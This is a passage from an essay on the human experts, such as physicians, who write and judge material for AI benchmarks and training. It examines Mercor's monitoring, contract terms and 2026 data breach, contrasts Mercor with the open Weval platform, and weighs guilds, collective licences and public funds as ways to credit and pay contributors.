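If C and R are equal, cutting reviews from ten to three raises the standard error by only about 10% and lowers the cost by 70%. The number of cases matters more. With 100 cases per specialty and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error for each specialty is about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for 1,000 cases. A hospital that only wants an overall score needs far fewer cases than one that wants to compare cardiology with dermatology.

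The estimate also assumes that doctors review every new version of a model. With HealthBench, doctors write the criteria once, and a model can then use them to mark any number of versions. This makes testing much cheaper but weakens the doctors' position, because OpenAI needs them again only when a test becomes too easy, leaks or proves faulty. HealthBench got a successor within a year, so doctors can expect to be asked back fairly often for now.

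The answers people write for AI training may become less valuable than their judgments of answers. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that a panel of physicians had rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of other physicians, but the company still needed doctors to make that comparison.

### Who keeps the record

Much of this work goes through companies such as Mercor, Surge and Scale. Surge and Scale hired thousands of people to write and rate answers for chatbots. Mercor began as a recruitment platform and now reports that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. It is the easiest of the three to examine because it publishes many of its rules for workers.

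Mercor uses software that tracks a worker's time, takes several screenshots an hour while the timer is running, and collects other signs of activity. Mercor also checks that the person doing the work is the one it hired, and requires workers to pass a background check. It could therefore easily sign an attestation that a practising physician had spent 100 hours reviewing a model's answers.

The physician would find it harder to benefit from that record. Mercor allows workers to say that they were contractors and to describe a project in general terms, but they may not discuss its clients, show examples of their work or use the work anywhere else. They must also sign a confidentiality and inventions assignment agreement, which Mercor says protects the client's intellectual property and data. Such agreements normally transfer ownership of the work. Workers can download the contracts they signed,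 but these do not show which models were later trained on their answers.

Weval, a platform from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, works almost the opposite way. Anyone can write a test consisting of prompts and criteria for a good answer. Weval runs the test on many models and publishes the results:

| | Mercor | Weval |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the record | Mercor and its client | The public, in an open repository |
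| Credit | Workers can't publicly link their work to a client | The submitter's account is visible, though it may be a pseudonym |
| Rights | The worker signs an inventions assignment agreement | The contributor puts the test in the public domain |
| Use in training | The client decides, and training is often the purpose | Anyone may train on it |
| Pay | Usually hourly | Usually none |

Weval credits the doctors who contribute to it without paying them, while a doctor who works for Mercor is paid but gets little public credit. Neither doctor can stop a developer from training on the questions, even though both projects have better records than any web crawl.

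### Pay, monitoring and a data breach

Advertised rates can be a poor guide to what people earn. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria for a company that managers identified only as "the client". The project paused two days after Katya started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Katya was counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the job's online training session.

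Companies can also lower pay rates. AI Productivity, a news site, reports that Mercor cut pay after a project with about 5,000 workers. Mercor justified the lower rate on the next project by promising steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours.

Less specialised workers earn far less. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for such time. Someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours who also waited eight hours unpaid would average $11.76 an hour. The survey is small, and one of its two sponsors is a union that wants these workers to organise, but the gap between $15 and the $400 advertised to lawyers is too large for these limitations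 to explain.

Detailed records can also hurt workers. If monitoring suggests that someone was idle or used forbidden tools, Mercor may reduce or reverse their payment. A company needs some protection against fraud, because an AI-written review under a doctor's name would be worthless to a hospital. But Mercor holds the screenshots, and it can use them to dispute a doctor's hours as well as to prove that the doctor did the work.

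In March 2026, attackers got into Mercor's systems through a corrupted version of LiteLLM, which is widely used open-source software. Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, puts the stolen data at several terabytes in *Mercor Data Breach*. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and a class action covers more than 40,000 people.

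By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions. Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, reports allegations that the breach exposed recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor strongly disputes what it calls "speculative claims" in the lawsuits. Whatever the courts decide, the more evidence a company collects about its workers, the more a breach can expose, and workers can't change leaked facial data as they could a password.

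Deleting the data afterwards is only a partial remedy. A worker can ask Mercor to delete their account, along with their résumé, interview and transcript, but not while a contract is active or a payment is being processed. Companies that have already seen the data may keep it.

The lawsuits also raise questions about consent and provenance. One allegation is that Mercor used recorded interviews to train AI models. Mercor tells workers that it trains its own recommendation models on their data but never uses interviews to train outside models. This promise covers what applicants provide to get work, not the paid work itself.

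The other allegation is that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies might own. For example, a lawyer paid to write a realistic contract might copy one from a former employer. Mercor could then have a complete record of the lawyer's identity, hours and signature but no permission from the contract's owner.

### Guilds that would hold the records

Vincent wants contributors to form guilds, unions, cooperatives or data trusts that would keep these records and bargain over how developers use members' work. Existing bodies, such as medical societies, could also do this. The groups would also check members' qualifications, settle disagreements about quality and help decide which tasks are safe or worth doing.

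A guild could verify the licence of the doctor who wrote 50 questions about drug doses, store the questions, and record separate permissions for testing, publication, training and resale. It would then sign an attestation, which need not name the doctor. If a developer wanted to train on the questions a year later, it would have to negotiate with the guild or use its existing copy without permission. If it did the latter, the guild could refuse to supply or sign the next set. Experts have this leverage because a developer can copy their old work for free but needs them for new work.

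Mercor's terms make that kind of bargaining difficult. The September 2025 version of its *Terms of service* required workers to discuss pay only through its platform. It also banned them from working for any client Mercor introduced them to, even unpaid, until two years after they left, unless Mercor agreed in writing. The ban on working for clients may not be enforceable in California, where Mercor is based and where the law voids many restrictions on taking other work. But a contractor who wants another project soon has little reason to challenge the ban in court.

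Mushkani proposes two tools that would give contributors more than a mention in a record. "Participation Credits" would reward people again when a test they contributed keeps finding faults in later versions of a system. "Capability Vouchers" would let authorised community representatives restrict or pause a particular function. Both would work only in organisations that had agreed to them, and Mushkani has checked the format of the records but not tried the scheme with real payments. Mushkani also warns that payment can lead to coercion and gaming. The credits still suit evaluation well because a computer can log each use of a test far more easily than anyone can measure the influence of a training document.

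Existing examples are small or do something different. The clinicians who wrote the criteria for Canvas Medical came through X Primary Care, a professional community that organised and worked with them. This is close to what a guild would do, but it involved only 19 named contributors, and Canvas Medical paid for the work and prepared the data for public release. Kenyan data workers have formed the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better conditions. Brave, a web browser with 101 million monthly users in September 2025, pays people to view advertisements, which takes no expertise and involves no collective bargaining. None of these supplies expert evaluation on a scale close to Mercor's.

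### What could go wrong with guilds

A guild that controlled most of the cardiologists willing to evaluate AI could restrict membership and charge hospitals and developers high prices. Vincent acknowledges the danger of cartels and wants several guilds to compete. Competition would limit prices but also weaken the bargaining power that guilds are supposed to provide.

The law may prevent such bargaining anyway. US competition law generally protects employees who bargain together, but independent contractors who agree on prices risk being treated as a cartel. Mercor says all its contracts are for independent contractors. A guild could avoid some of the risk by employing its members or selling a joint product, such as a finished test, but it would then have to pay wages and find customers.

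Credentials create a different problem, because it is easy to check whether someone is a licensed physician and much harder to check whether a person without a licence gives good advice. A guild that admitted only physicians would exclude nurses, who may know more about how patients actually take their medicines. Patients would have even less chance of joining. Vincent chose doctors as an example partly because they have credentials and professional bodies, and thinks the approach could extend to other knowledge work. It would be hardest to extend to people whose only evidence of expertise is years of helpful forum posts.

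If customers reward visible expertise, developers will advertise large numbers of experts. OpenAI has reported 262 physicians for HealthBench, 260 for ChatGPT Health and 190 for HealthBench Professional. These add up to 712, but a company spokesperson told Becker's that many of the ChatGPT Health physicians had also worked on HealthBench. If the groups overlapped completely, there would be only 262. OpenAI did not add up the figures, but an app maker combining several attestations easily could.

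Counts of training documents would be even easier to inflate, since a developer could add thousands of doctors' social media posts to its data and truthfully advertise more text by doctors. Vincent expects some gaming and relies on careful design and on professional bodies that protect the value of their credentials. A few extra fields would help, such as a stable anonymous number for each expert, the hours worked, and the share of the data or answers each expert covered. These fields would not prevent a guild that earned a fee for each signature from approving careless work.

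Vincent also concedes that attestations would shift some trust from developers to whoever verifies the records. Certifiers could become too close to the companies they check, or set requirements that only large developers could afford. Public rules on who may certify, and under what standards, would reduce these risks. But a certifier that depends on a few developers for its income would be in much the same position as many evaluators now.

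None of these objections shows that contributors would be better off without records. A doctor who can prove what they wrote has a stronger position in a dispute over pay or misuse. But the doctor or their representative has to hold the record, and a contract or law has to give it force. Vincent agrees that visibility alone does not create bargaining power.

### Could the gains reach scraped authors?

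Evaluators pay a doctor for writing they need that doesn't exist yet, but they have no such reason to pay the nurse, whose post has been on the web since 2015. Better contracts for doctors will not change that on their own. If expert data replaces some scraped text, developers may have even less reason to negotiate with the people who wrote that text.

A guild could connect the two groups by bargaining for old and new work together. Suppose a nursing association supplies evaluators to a developer that can't easily find them elsewhere. It could refuse to renew the contract unless the developer also paid into a fund for nurses whose earlier writing was in the training data. This is the most plausible way for evaluation to lead to payment for scraped work, because the association could withhold something the developer needs. But its current evaluators would have to risk their own income for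 other people, many of whom aren't members.

Platforms can get paid for data more directly, but they often keep the money. Before its 2024 stock market listing, Reddit disclosed that data licensing deals it had signed that January were worth $203 million in total over two to three years. Google was reportedly paying about $60 million a year. The money went to the company, although its users had written much of what it was selling. Splitting the whole sum equally among the site's roughly 73 million daily users at the time would have given each of them less than $3. Users could demand a say when such contracts come up for renewal, and a threat to stop posting would give them more leverage than a claim on old posts.

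Collective licences can pay authors for work that already exists. In Britain, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which has more than 100,000 members, distributes money from photocopying and scanning licences. The planned British licence for AI training could distribute money in a similar way, as long as there are records of works and their owners. It would suit people who have published books and articles much better than people who have posted on forums under usernames.

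Lawsuits can produce larger payments, as in Anthropic's settlement with book authors, but that settlement came from copyright claims and was unrelated to demand for evaluation.

For people like the nurse, a public fund might be more realistic than any system of individual records. Governments could tax AI companies and spend the money on a general dividend, or on libraries, forums and other places where people share knowledge. Vincent considers a dividend useful as a temporary measure but not the final goal, because it gives contributors no continuing relationship with developers. A dividend would at least pay the nurse without anyone having to find the post, but the nurse would get no credit for the post and no say in whether the next model could use it.
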